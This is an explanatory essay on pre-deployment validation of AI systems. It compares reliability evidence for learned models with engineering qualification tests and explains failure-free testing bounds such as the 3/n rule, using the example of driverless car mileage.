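# Pre-deployment validation of AI systems: evidence standards and the accumulation of test experience

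## What must be shown before an AI system is released

Pre-deployment validation means finding out, before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into use, whether the evidence about it justifies relying on it. A developer, and sometimes a customer or a regulator, must decide whether the record of tests is good enough. The worth of that record is much harder to state than it is for a bridge or a valve, because there is usually no equivalent of the physical laws that connect their tests to untested conditions when a system's behaviour comes from training on data. Someone must first specify what the record is supposed to support before its worth can be stated at all.

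### Validation and verification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoting the international standard ISO 9000 in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Verification is narrower and checks that the developers built what their specification describes. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the needs of whoever will run the system, which verification does not. Usage of the two terms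 in AI is still unsettled, and NIST asked for comments on both definitions when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

A system can pass verification and still be wrong for its use. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and 53 other people were seriously injured. The software blocked reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed, as its specification required. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes the problem to the specification. The requirement was to block reverse thrust only in the air, but the specification was written as if uncompressed gear always meant the plane was flying.

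Airbus had a specification to check against, but a learned system has no complete one. Nobody can write down whether every possible camera image shows a pedestrian, or what a good reply to every possible email would be, which is largely why developers turn to training. The requirements that do exist are scattered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with physical machines that have learned parts, lists regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations among the places they appear. NIST's outline adds that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, and that formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) is not generally achievable for large models.

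Partial specifications remain useful. A rule such as "never send mail to an address outside this list" is precise, and ordinary code around the model can enforce it. But *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for checking software that AI agents write, points out that verification checks only whether a product meets its specification, not whether the specification captures what people want. The second question is most of the problem for a learned system.

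### Where a learned system's behaviour comes from

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start with more or less arbitrary values. For each of an enormous number of examples, the training program compares the model's output with the wanted output and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A language model first trains on predicting the next piece of text in existing documents, and later training reinforces the answers that human or automated graders prefer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for US government test teams, lists typical sizes of hundreds of millions of parameters for a vision model and billions for a language model.

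The code that developers write by hand describes the training procedure and the arithmetic. The same code could produce a model that behaves well or one that behaves badly, because the difference lies in the parameters, which, according to the guidebook, generally have no straightforward interpretation. So developers find out what a model does mostly by running it.

Good results from an AI system at two neighbouring test points do not guarantee a good result between them. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range, and engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. But with many common learning techniques, according to the guidebook, a small change in input can produce a sudden large change in output, and in most cases no theory predicts where these jumps will occur.

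Even an identical request can produce different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can diverge after a few words. The earlier conversation, the documents the service retrieves and the operator's background instructions may also differ without the user seeing it. Rewording a request can change the output too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment shows how far behaviour can vary but not how often users would encounter the bad formats, which matters at least as much for a release decision.

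### Failures and how often they happen

A failure is an outcome that someone has defined in advance as unacceptable, and a fault is the defect that causes it. The number of faults is a poor guide to the number of failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

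The failure rate is the probability of failure per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile, a request or a task. It depends on the users as well as the system. Suppose a drinks machine in a railway station sometimes takes the money and delivers nothing. This failure happens on 1 in 1,000 purchases with coins, 1 in 500 with cards and 1 in 20 with banknotes. At the station, 70% of customers use coins, 25% use cards and 5% use notes. The situations in which a system is used, and how often each occurs, are called its operational profile. With the station's profile, the machine fails on about 4 in 1,000 purchases. In a market hall where 50% of customers use coins, 20% use cards and 30% use notes, the same machine fails on about 16 in 1,000.

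The owner does not know these figures. If she makes 300 trial purchases in the station's mix and every one works, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 1 in 100, a limit called a confidence bound. If the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, all 300 purchases would work less than 5% of the time. She learns very little from this trial about the failure rate in the market hall.

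The reliability of language models also depends on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks under a given operational profile. In the paper's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A published average over the two sets would match neither the roughly 87% correct answers seen by someone who drew nine questions in ten from the easier set, nor the roughly 59% seen by someone who drew nine in ten from the harder set.

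### A claim in five parts

The claim "The system is 99% reliable" is too incomplete to support a decision. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives a better example: with a stated level of confidence, the probability of 1,000 hours of processor time without failure, in a defined environment, is at least 0.995. A usable claim of this kind must specify what counts as a failure, the conditions of use, the rate, the confidence and the amount of future use it covers.

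Failures with different consequences need separate claims about how often they occur. The National Research Council gives the example of a rail signal, where a wrong "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours, because the first causes a delay and the second may kill. The failure rate is a property of the system, while confidence reflects how well the evidence supports the claimed rate, so more testing can raise confidence without making the system any better.

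The amount of future use matters because even a low failure rate can produce frequent failures under heavy use. In another of the Council's examples, a protection system may fail once in a thousand demands, on the assumption of at most ten demands a year. That comes to one failure a century. If the plant makes a thousand demands a year, the system fails about once a year. The future use must also be of the same system, since the Council treats a modified system as a new one. For a language-model service, Zhao counts the background instructions, filters and document retrieval as part of the system, along with the model's parameters.

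The two example claims below concern a driverless car and a language-model agent that handles email. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, here by reading, sending, filing and deleting messages.

| Part of the claim | Driverless car | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A death in a crash involving the car | The agent sends, forwards or deletes mail without the user's authority |
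| Conditions of use | Paid rides in one city, day and night, on streets with limits up to 45 miles per hour, without snow or ice | Office workers' inboxes in English, with their usual mix of scheduling, replies, filing and unsolicited mail |
| Rate | Below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | Below 1 failure per 10,000 tasks |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Future use | The next 50 million miles on the present software | The next million tasks with the present model, instructions and permissions |

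The limit on the car's death rate comes from human driving. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, puts deaths in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 the year before. This is an average over every road, vehicle and kind of weather in the country, so a fair comparison would need the human rate for the same city streets. Deaths are also so rare that test driving produces evidence slowly. A fleet with a death rate exactly at the limit would average about half a death in 50 million miles, with a better than even chance of none. Supporting the claim by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles without a death. Assessors can instead count more common events, such as minor crashes or moments when a human takes over, but they have to assume some relation between those events and deaths.

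For the email agent, the acceptable failure rate is a choice that isn't based on a human baseline. One failure in 10,000 tasks would mean about a hundred unauthorised actions in a million tasks, and whether that is tolerable depends on whether the agent deletes a newsletter or forwards a contract to a competitor. A stricter claim would count minor and serious failures separately. The rate is measured per whole task, from the user's request to its completion, because the agent may send the wrong message at the tenth step after nine correct ones. Someone also has to judge whether the user authorised each action, and Zhao notes that human raters disagree and that models acting as judges have their own biases.

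The conditions of use are probably the weakest part of this second claim. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's requests by difficulty and estimating each group's share from a log of use. Before release the log is missing or comes from somebody else's users, so the developer has to state the expected shares and justify them. Memory also complicates the claim, because ten thousand linked tasks can hold much less information than ten thousand separate ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task begins in a fresh session, and they say that agents whose tasks affect one another through memory need a different model. Some of the unsolicited mail may also come from people who have studied the agent and planted instructions for it. Past frequencies do not show how an opponent who adapts will behave, which is one reason Zhao keeps security as a separate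 argument alongside reliability.

### The decisions and the evidence for them

A developer must decide at least three times whether it has enough evidence to proceed. The first decision is whether to continue training. A model that can already run programs or reach a network may do damage before it has any users, so the evidence must cover failures that could occur inside the training environment. That evidence soon goes out of date because the model is still changing. The second decision is whether to let the developer's own staff use the system. They are few, the developer knows who they are, and they can report trouble and stop, but they may also give the system access to valuable code and data. The third decision is whether to release the system to the public. Public use has the widest and least known operational profile, and it includes people who try to make the system fail. A clean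 record among staff supports public release only to the extent that the public's tasks resemble the staff's. For example, an email agent that engineers have tested on their own mail has hardly been tested on the kind of mail a law firm receives.

Weapons testing has long had such gates. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the US Air Force's sequence, in which developmental testing checks technical specifications and operational testing then has representative personnel use the system under realistic conditions. An aircraft that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. The study committee concluded that the two stages cannot be cleanly separated for AI, because models need retraining as conditions change. It said deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

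Several kinds of evidence can support these decisions. Engineers can qualify a design by showing, through test and analysis, that it meets its requirements with margin. They can also count failure-free runs, evaluate a model on prepared tasks, or simulate situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Staged release, records of systems already in use, and case reports of failures add experience from outside the laboratory. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine all this evidence.

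Much of this evidence was not designed to estimate a failure rate. Zhao likens fault-finding tests to a driving lesson, where the instructor concentrates on the hard manoeuvres, and acceptance tests to the driving examination. Difficult cases are good at exposing weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them does not estimate its failure rate in ordinary use unless the assessor knows how often each case occurs and reweights the results. For conventional software, the National Research Council expected that tests alone would not fully support the claim, and it relied on analysis of the software to supply the rest. Analysing a learned model's parameters reveals much less, so the claim depends more on the tests.

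## Qualification testing in engineering and the physical laws behind it

Makers of aircraft engines, bridges and circuit boards also approve designs after tests much shorter than the product's working life. A jet engine that has passed a 150-hour endurance test may then fly for more than 10,000 hours before it is removed from the aircraft. Short tests can qualify a design because engineers understand much of the physics of how parts fail. Whether the same practice would work for a learned system depends on how much comparable knowledge exists about how learned systems fail.

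### Loads above the expected maximum

A strength test begins with an estimate of the greatest load that a part will meet in service, known as the limit load. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the rules for large helicopters normally require parts to withstand 1.5 times this load, and the rules for large aeroplanes (2010) use the same factor of safety. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must therefore hold 150. The extra 50 tonnes allow for errors in the load estimate, metal slightly weaker than the specification and small damage that nobody notices. To test the wing, engineers fix it to a rig, pull it upwards in steps with hydraulic jacks and measure how far it bends at each step.

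Stress in the metal rises steadily with the load, so a wing that holds 150 tonnes will also hold any lighter load in the same position, and engineers don't need to test each one. Repeated light loads can still crack metal through fatigue, a different mechanism, so engineers test for it separately by loading and unloading the structure many thousands of times.

### The 150-hour engine test

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Endurance test* requires most aeroplane engines to run for at least 150 hours. The manufacturer repeats a six-hour sequence 25 times.

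| Part of the sequence | Time |
|---|---|
| Five-minute periods at takeoff power and at idle, in turn | 1 hour |
| Maximum continuous power in 15 of the sequences, takeoff power in the other 10 | 30 minutes |
| Maximum continuous power | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| At least 15 steps between maximum continuous speed and idle | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Six rapid accelerations from idle to takeoff power and back | 30 minutes |

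In total, the engine spends 18.75 hours at takeoff power and 45 hours at maximum continuous power, the highest setting it may hold without a time limit. Gas and oil temperatures must stay at their permitted maximum during these runs, except in periods too short for them to settle. The manufacturer must also start the engine 100 times, including 25 times after a stop of at least two hours. *Calibration tests* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires the manufacturer to measure any change in the engine's power afterwards. The manufacturer then takes the engine apart and inspects the pieces.

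Ordinary flying is much gentler than this. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Engine Overtorque Test, Calibration Test, Endurance Test, and Teardown Inspection*, describes the test as an accelerated durability test that does not simulate service. The agency once accepted some tests closer to normal operation, but stopped because it judged them not equivalent.

The 150-hour engine test was designed to target creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, which usually limited an engine's life when the test took its present format in 1957. Creep speeds up with temperature and stress, so running an engine at maximum temperature and speed uses up its life faster. Turbines of that period needed overhaul after a few hundred hours, so 150 hours at those limits used a sizable part of their life.

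Modern engines are poorly suited to the endurance test, according to *Alternate Test to 14CFR33.87 Endurance Test* (2017), a report by industry and regulators for the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee. The engines reach their maximum fan speed, core speed and temperature at different points of a flight, but the test requires all three at once. In a sample of more than 2.5 million flight hours, no engine reached several limits at the same time. Manufacturers have to modify an engine to run the test, so the engine they test differs from the one they will sell.

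Nearly half of the failures in the test involve the turbine, compared with less than 6% of failures in service. Part of this gap may reflect a benefit of the test, since manufacturers can fix the turbine faults it exposes before the engine enters service. But ARAC attributes many of the test failures to the modifications and to running the engine beyond its normal thrust. For 11 engine models, most of the safety directives in the first three years of service concerned external parts such as tubes and brackets, and others concerned control software. None of these directives matched a detailed finding from the 150-hour test.

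The report proposes an alternative that counts damage instead of hours. The manufacturer calculates how much creep life an hour at each setting uses up in the critical turbine parts, then adds up the whole test. In one worked example the engine runs for 30.7 hours at takeoff settings and 70.7 hours at maximum continuous settings, and in another it runs for 17.9 and 130.7 hours. Both programmes do about 20% more creep damage than the original test was meant to do, because the longer time at lower temperatures makes up for the shorter time at higher ones. Engineers can exchange time for temperature this way only because they have measured how creep depends on both. The committee accepted a revised version in June 2021, according to ARAC's *Engine Harmonization Working Group* (2021), but as of May 2025 the rule had not changed since 2012 and did not include the alternative.

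Endurance testing examines an engine's design. Every engine the factory then builds must also pass a shorter acceptance test, which can reveal manufacturing errors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Tests* requires break-in runs, measurements of fuel and oil consumption, and at least five hours at maximum continuous power. If takeoff power is higher, those five hours must include 30 minutes at takeoff power.

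### Six weeks in an oven

Heat ages electronic parts as well, and for many kinds of failure the Arrhenius equation gives the size of the effect. It relates the rate of a chemical reaction to temperature:

rate = A × exp(−E / kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that atoms need before they can react or move, and A is a constant for the material. If a part fails once a certain amount of reaction has taken place, its life is inversely proportional to the rate. Dividing its life in use by its life in a hot oven gives the acceleration factor, and A cancels out:

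acceleration factor = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_oven)]

Suppose a circuit will run at 55 °C and fails through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. Engineers test samples in an oven at 125 °C. The difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures, 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, is 0.000536. Multiplying this by the activation energy divided by Boltzmann's constant, about 8,120, gives an exponent of 4.35 and an acceleration factor of about 78. A thousand hours in the oven, or six weeks, are therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of service, which is nearly nine years.

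The acceleration factor depends heavily on the activation energy. If the activation energy were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the factor would be only 22, and the six-week test would represent about two and a half years of use. Engineers therefore have to measure the activation energy. They can run one batch at 125 °C and another at 145 °C until the parts fail. If the first batch lasts 2,650 hours and the second lasts 1,000, the equation gives an activation energy of 0.7. Testing a third batch at another temperature shows whether the results follow the equation.

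The calculation covers only the mechanism it describes. If the same circuit also corrodes through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, six weeks in the oven represent only about nine months of that corrosion, and the test may end before any of it shows. Vibration may break a solder joint that steady heat leaves intact. An oven that is too hot may soften a plastic that would stay hard in service, causing failures that would not occur in normal use. Engineers therefore open the failed parts to find out what went wrong.

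### What the short tests rely on

Four features of hardware make these tests informative. Hardware's behavior varies continuously with conditions, so engineers can infer how a wing behaves at 91 tonnes from tests at other loads. They can identify a stress, such as load or heat, and increase it during a test. If they know the mechanism of failure, they can calculate how many years of service the increase represents. Units of one design are also nearly alike, so a result from one engine can apply to thousands of others.

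As technology changes, engineers have to update their knowledge of failure mechanisms. ARAC gives the example of ceramic parts, which are less prone to creep but may fail in new ways under repeated heating and cooling. These parts could easily pass a test of creep alone, which would not detect the new failures.

### Software and combinations of events

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that software lacks the continuity that other engineers rely on. Continuous functions describe most analogue equipment, so a small change in input produces a small change in output within the equipment's working range. A program moves between an enormous number of separate states, and changing a single bit can send it down a different path.

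Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, because testers cannot assume continuity in software, good results at two points do not show that it works at the points between them. Testers also usually have no stress to increase, since software fails when particular events coincide, not when a load becomes too great. In the Warsaw landing, for example, a harder touchdown would probably have compressed the landing gear on both sides sooner and allowed reverse thrust, so tests with progressively harder landings would have hidden the fault.

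Testers can increase some of the stresses on software. For example, they can use a load test to find out whether a booking website runs out of memory at ten times its normal traffic. But a program that miscalculates fares for journeys beginning on 29 February will do so at any level of traffic. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knew how to measure the stress of a program's environment in a way that would let testers use results from one environment to make predictions for another.

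In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) traces the difference to the source of the failures. Software has no material that wears out, so all its failures come from design faults. Conventional reliability theory deals with components that break at random and does not cover design faults. Design faults are also why building the same function in circuits instead of code is usually no solution. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a circuit of similar complexity may be just as hard to validate.

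### Learned models compared with both

A learned model shares some features with hardware and others with conventional software.

| Feature | Hardware | Conventional software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Usual within the working range | Testers cannot assume it | Common on average, with sudden changes that are hard to predict |
| Stress to increase | Load, heat, speed, vibration | Traffic and volume of data, for some failures | Fog, noise or length of task, for some failures |
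| Mechanism of failure | Often known, such as creep or fatigue | Design faults | Faults acquired in training, mostly with no known mechanism |
| Likeness of units | Nearly alike | Identical copies | Identical copies |
| Margin | The designer can choose it, within limits | The designer has little control over it | The developer can set it around the model but not inside it |

The case for continuity is stronger for neural networks, the usual form of learned model, than for hand-written code. A network mainly multiplies, adds and applies simple curves, with few of the explicit branches found in a program. Training works because a small change in a parameter generally produces a small change in the output. Networks also correctly answer many examples absent from their training data, which would be hard to explain if similar inputs did not usually get similar answers.

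A continuous function can still change very abruptly. For example, one simple component of neural networks turns a number x into 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), where w is a parameter. When w is 1, the output rises from 1% to 99% as x goes from about −4.6 to 4.6. When w is 1,000, the same rise happens over less than a hundredth of a unit. Both curves are continuous, but a tester who samples x at whole numbers would see a sudden jump in the second and would not know where between two samples it occurred.

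Decisions based on a model's output add true jumps in behavior. If a car brakes whenever the estimated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 50%, a drop from 51% to 49% means it doesn't brake. Similarly, an email agent either sends a message or does not. Text is also discrete, so there is no midpoint between "send it" and "don't send it" where a tester could look for a gradual change.

Smoothness, the tendency to treat similar inputs alike, supports claims about average performance much better than claims about rare failures. A vision model that treats similar images alike 99.9% of the time is smooth enough to be useful, but whether it fails only once in a million images depends on what happens in the other 0.1%.

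Testers can often make a model perform worse by adding a stress, such as fog in a camera image or longer tasks for an agent. A wing that withstands a high load will also withstand a lower one, but no such rule holds for fog. A model that recognises pedestrians in thick fog may still miss one in light fog with a low sun behind them, perhaps because its training data contained few such scenes. Severe tests are still a good way to find failures, but passing them does not establish that the model is safe in mild conditions.

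Some researchers have nevertheless applied the vocabulary of hardware reliability to AI. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses measures such as the mean time between failures, and describes models as ageing when new data drift away from the training data. Its example is a model that judges the mood of social media posts and becomes less accurate as slang changes. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the "bathtub curve" to AI. On this curve, failures are frequent at first, then settle at a lower rate, then increase as parts wear out, though the post acknowledges that the wear in AI is not physical.

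These measures can be useful for keeping records, but the physical laws behind them in engineering do not apply to the model. Its parameters stay the same while slang changes, and heat cannot speed up that change predictably, as it can the ageing of a component. The post also classes a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car struck a pedestrian, as a random failure, although by its own account the system had no training for people who cross the road outside a crossing. The timing of the encounter may have been random, but another copy of the system would probably have failed in the same situation.

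A test result from one copy of an AI model applies to every identical copy, with no allowance for differences in manufacture, but the copies also share every fault. If each of an aircraft's two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. If a vision model fails on 1 in 10,000 images, a second copy fails on the same images and adds no protection. Two copies of a language model can give different answers because of random sampling, so a second copy helps against occasional errors, but it helps much less against a fault that makes the wrong answer likely every time.

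A second model from another developer would help more, though probably less than the multiplication suggests. Littlewood cites experiments in which different versions of a conventional program, written for the same job, did not fail independently. Estimating how much their failures overlapped seemed as hard as testing the combined system directly. The failures of models trained on much the same data may well overlap in a similar way.

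Safety margin is the main engineering tool that developers of learned models lack. An engineer who wants a stronger beam can make it thicker and calculate how much stronger it will be. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software designers have very little ability to plan reliability in this way, and the same is true of people who train models. More data or a larger model may reduce the failure rate, and average error falls with some regularity, but this does not give the developer a safety factor of 1.5 against a particular failure. A high confidence score is no substitute, because the same model produces the score, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

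Developers can still build safety margin into the system around the model. A car at 30 miles per hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after half a second's delay, stops in about 22 metres. Requiring the car to detect pedestrians at 60 metres therefore leaves room for a late detection. The braking distance on a given road surface follows from physics, but only tests of the model can show how often it detects the pedestrian in time. For an email agent, ordinary code can limit the number of messages per hour or hold deleted mail for 30 days, which reduces the damage from a failure but doesn't make the failure less likely.

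### How much of the practice carries over

Hardware tests are imperfect too. The engine directives addressed faults in brackets, tubes and software that the endurance test had missed, and ARAC found that the test had recently missed some turbine failures as well. Design faults can remain in complex equipment after every physical test, just as they can in a program. Comparing learned models with hardware is therefore unfair if it assumes that engineers fully understand the hardware. Qualification works best for failures with known physical mechanisms, such as creep, and a learned model resembles the engine problems that qualification handles worst.

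Several qualification practices are still worth keeping. Engineers write down the conditions and pass criteria before the test, and they test at the edges of permitted use. The problem they have with modified engines also arises with AI, where a developer may test a model with different filters, instructions or tools from those in the released product. The equivalent of acceptance testing is checking that every installed copy has the same parameters and settings as the tested one. The cameras, computers and brakes of a driverless car are ordinary hardware, so engineers can qualify them in ovens and on vibration tables.

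The acceleration factor does not apply to AI systems. Without a known failure mechanism and a stress that speeds it up, developers have no basis for treating six weeks of testing as nine years of use. They can save time by running thousands of copies at once, and may finish a million test tasks in a day. But each task counts only once, and only to the extent that it resembles the tasks users will bring.

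## How much a run of failure-free tests proves

Without an acceleration factor, a developer has to count tests one by one. An AI system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure probably has a low failure rate, but the rate could still be far too high for a service with millions of users. A short calculation from probability theory estimates how high the rate could be, and it works for any kind of system as long as its assumptions hold.

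### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability p, and the tests are independent, so that failing one does not change the chance of failing another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% confidence bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For the 300 successful purchases from the drinks machine, the rule gives the bound of 1 in 100. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 takes 4,602 failure-free tests, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

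If the email agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a day, the tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day, though the agent may fail far less often, or never. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure probability by volume to compare language models. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, as many tasks as the service handles in three days.

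The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the system is good. If 20 agents each fail once in 10,000 tasks on average, and a developer gives each of them 30,000 tasks, at least one will probably finish without a failure by luck. A developer who tries many versions and reports only the failure-free run therefore has weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Good systems can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks has half the claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a 74% chance. A tester can plan from the start to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 47,000 tasks.

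A run of tests without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't provide an estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes 2,000 runs per language model that typically produced no failures, which puts each model's failure rate below about 1 in 670. These results could not show whether further training had made failures rarer. Estimating a rate takes many more tests than bounding it. About 300,000 failure-free tests would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million tests.

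The rule also assumes that the tests have the same mix of situations as real use, that the system stays the same, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses a random half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of one kind, no number of failure-free tests puts an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

### The chance of a failure in the next period

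A user may care more about whether the system will run for the next month without failing than about a bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini address this question with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates. After the test, she multiplies each weight by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

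For a system that runs continuously, the chance of t₀ hours without failure at a rate of λ failures per hour is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini give every rate the same weight at the start, to represent an assessor who knows nothing. Averaging over the weights after t₀ clean hours gives the chance R(t) of surviving another t hours:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours the assessor should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The chance of no failure is 99% over the next 10 hours and 9% over the next 10,000. The same formula is a close enough approximation for tasks. After 10,000 failure-free tasks, the email agent has an even chance of failing within the next 10,000, and a service with 100 million tasks a day handles that many in about nine seconds.

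Littlewood and Strigini admit that equal weights are unrealistic, since few engineers would consider ten failures an hour as plausible as one a year. So they also worked out what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their most favourable example, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the testing raised it by only four percentage points.

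### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires its critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this target reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Each aircraft carries many such systems. If the target were ten times weaker, each system that just met it would cause about one catastrophe on average over the same 30 years.

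Nobody can verify a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing before the aircraft enters service. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

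Finding and repairing faults is quicker than waiting for a perfect record, but it has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system, with both times in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

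Test time rose almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. The estimates also assume that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it has not. This risk is probably greater when developers retrain a model to remove one bad behaviour, because retraining can change many parameters at once.

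Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for six experimental programs, generously assuming that it would continue indefinitely. In one program, removing six bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. To reach the aviation target, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

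Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are equivalent to more than a million years of use. Flight controls don't qualify, since they process ten or more inputs a second. Testing many copies of an email agent at once brings it much closer to qualifying, but it also handles far more than one task a month in service. Someone must also decide whether each result was correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this can take much longer than producing the result.

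In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. When tests can be that long, doubts about the test equipment and about how results are judged matter more than the number of tests. They also said that the limit on what anyone can validate depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and that many readers were wrong to think they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

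Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by asking for good development practice instead of setting a numerical failure rate for software. Some engineers defend this because the rate is untestable anyway, and others consider probabilities meaningless for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices still requires judging which would lead to fewer accidents, and this is a judgement about probability. Their argument is convincing, but it does not supply the missing evidence. British nuclear guidance of the time did not let plant designers assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower rate had to add separate protection.

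### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars have a much easier target, because people crash far more often than aircraft systems fail. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles the cars must drive to show they meet it. They treated each mile as an independent test with a constant chance of failure and used the 2013 US death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the human benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

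A lower confidence level requires considerably fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level about 64 million miles would be enough. Testing for less serious events also takes less driving, with equivalent figures of 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

A perfect record is the cheapest case. If the cars do cause some deaths, and the developer wants to show that they are safer than people, the distances grow enormously:

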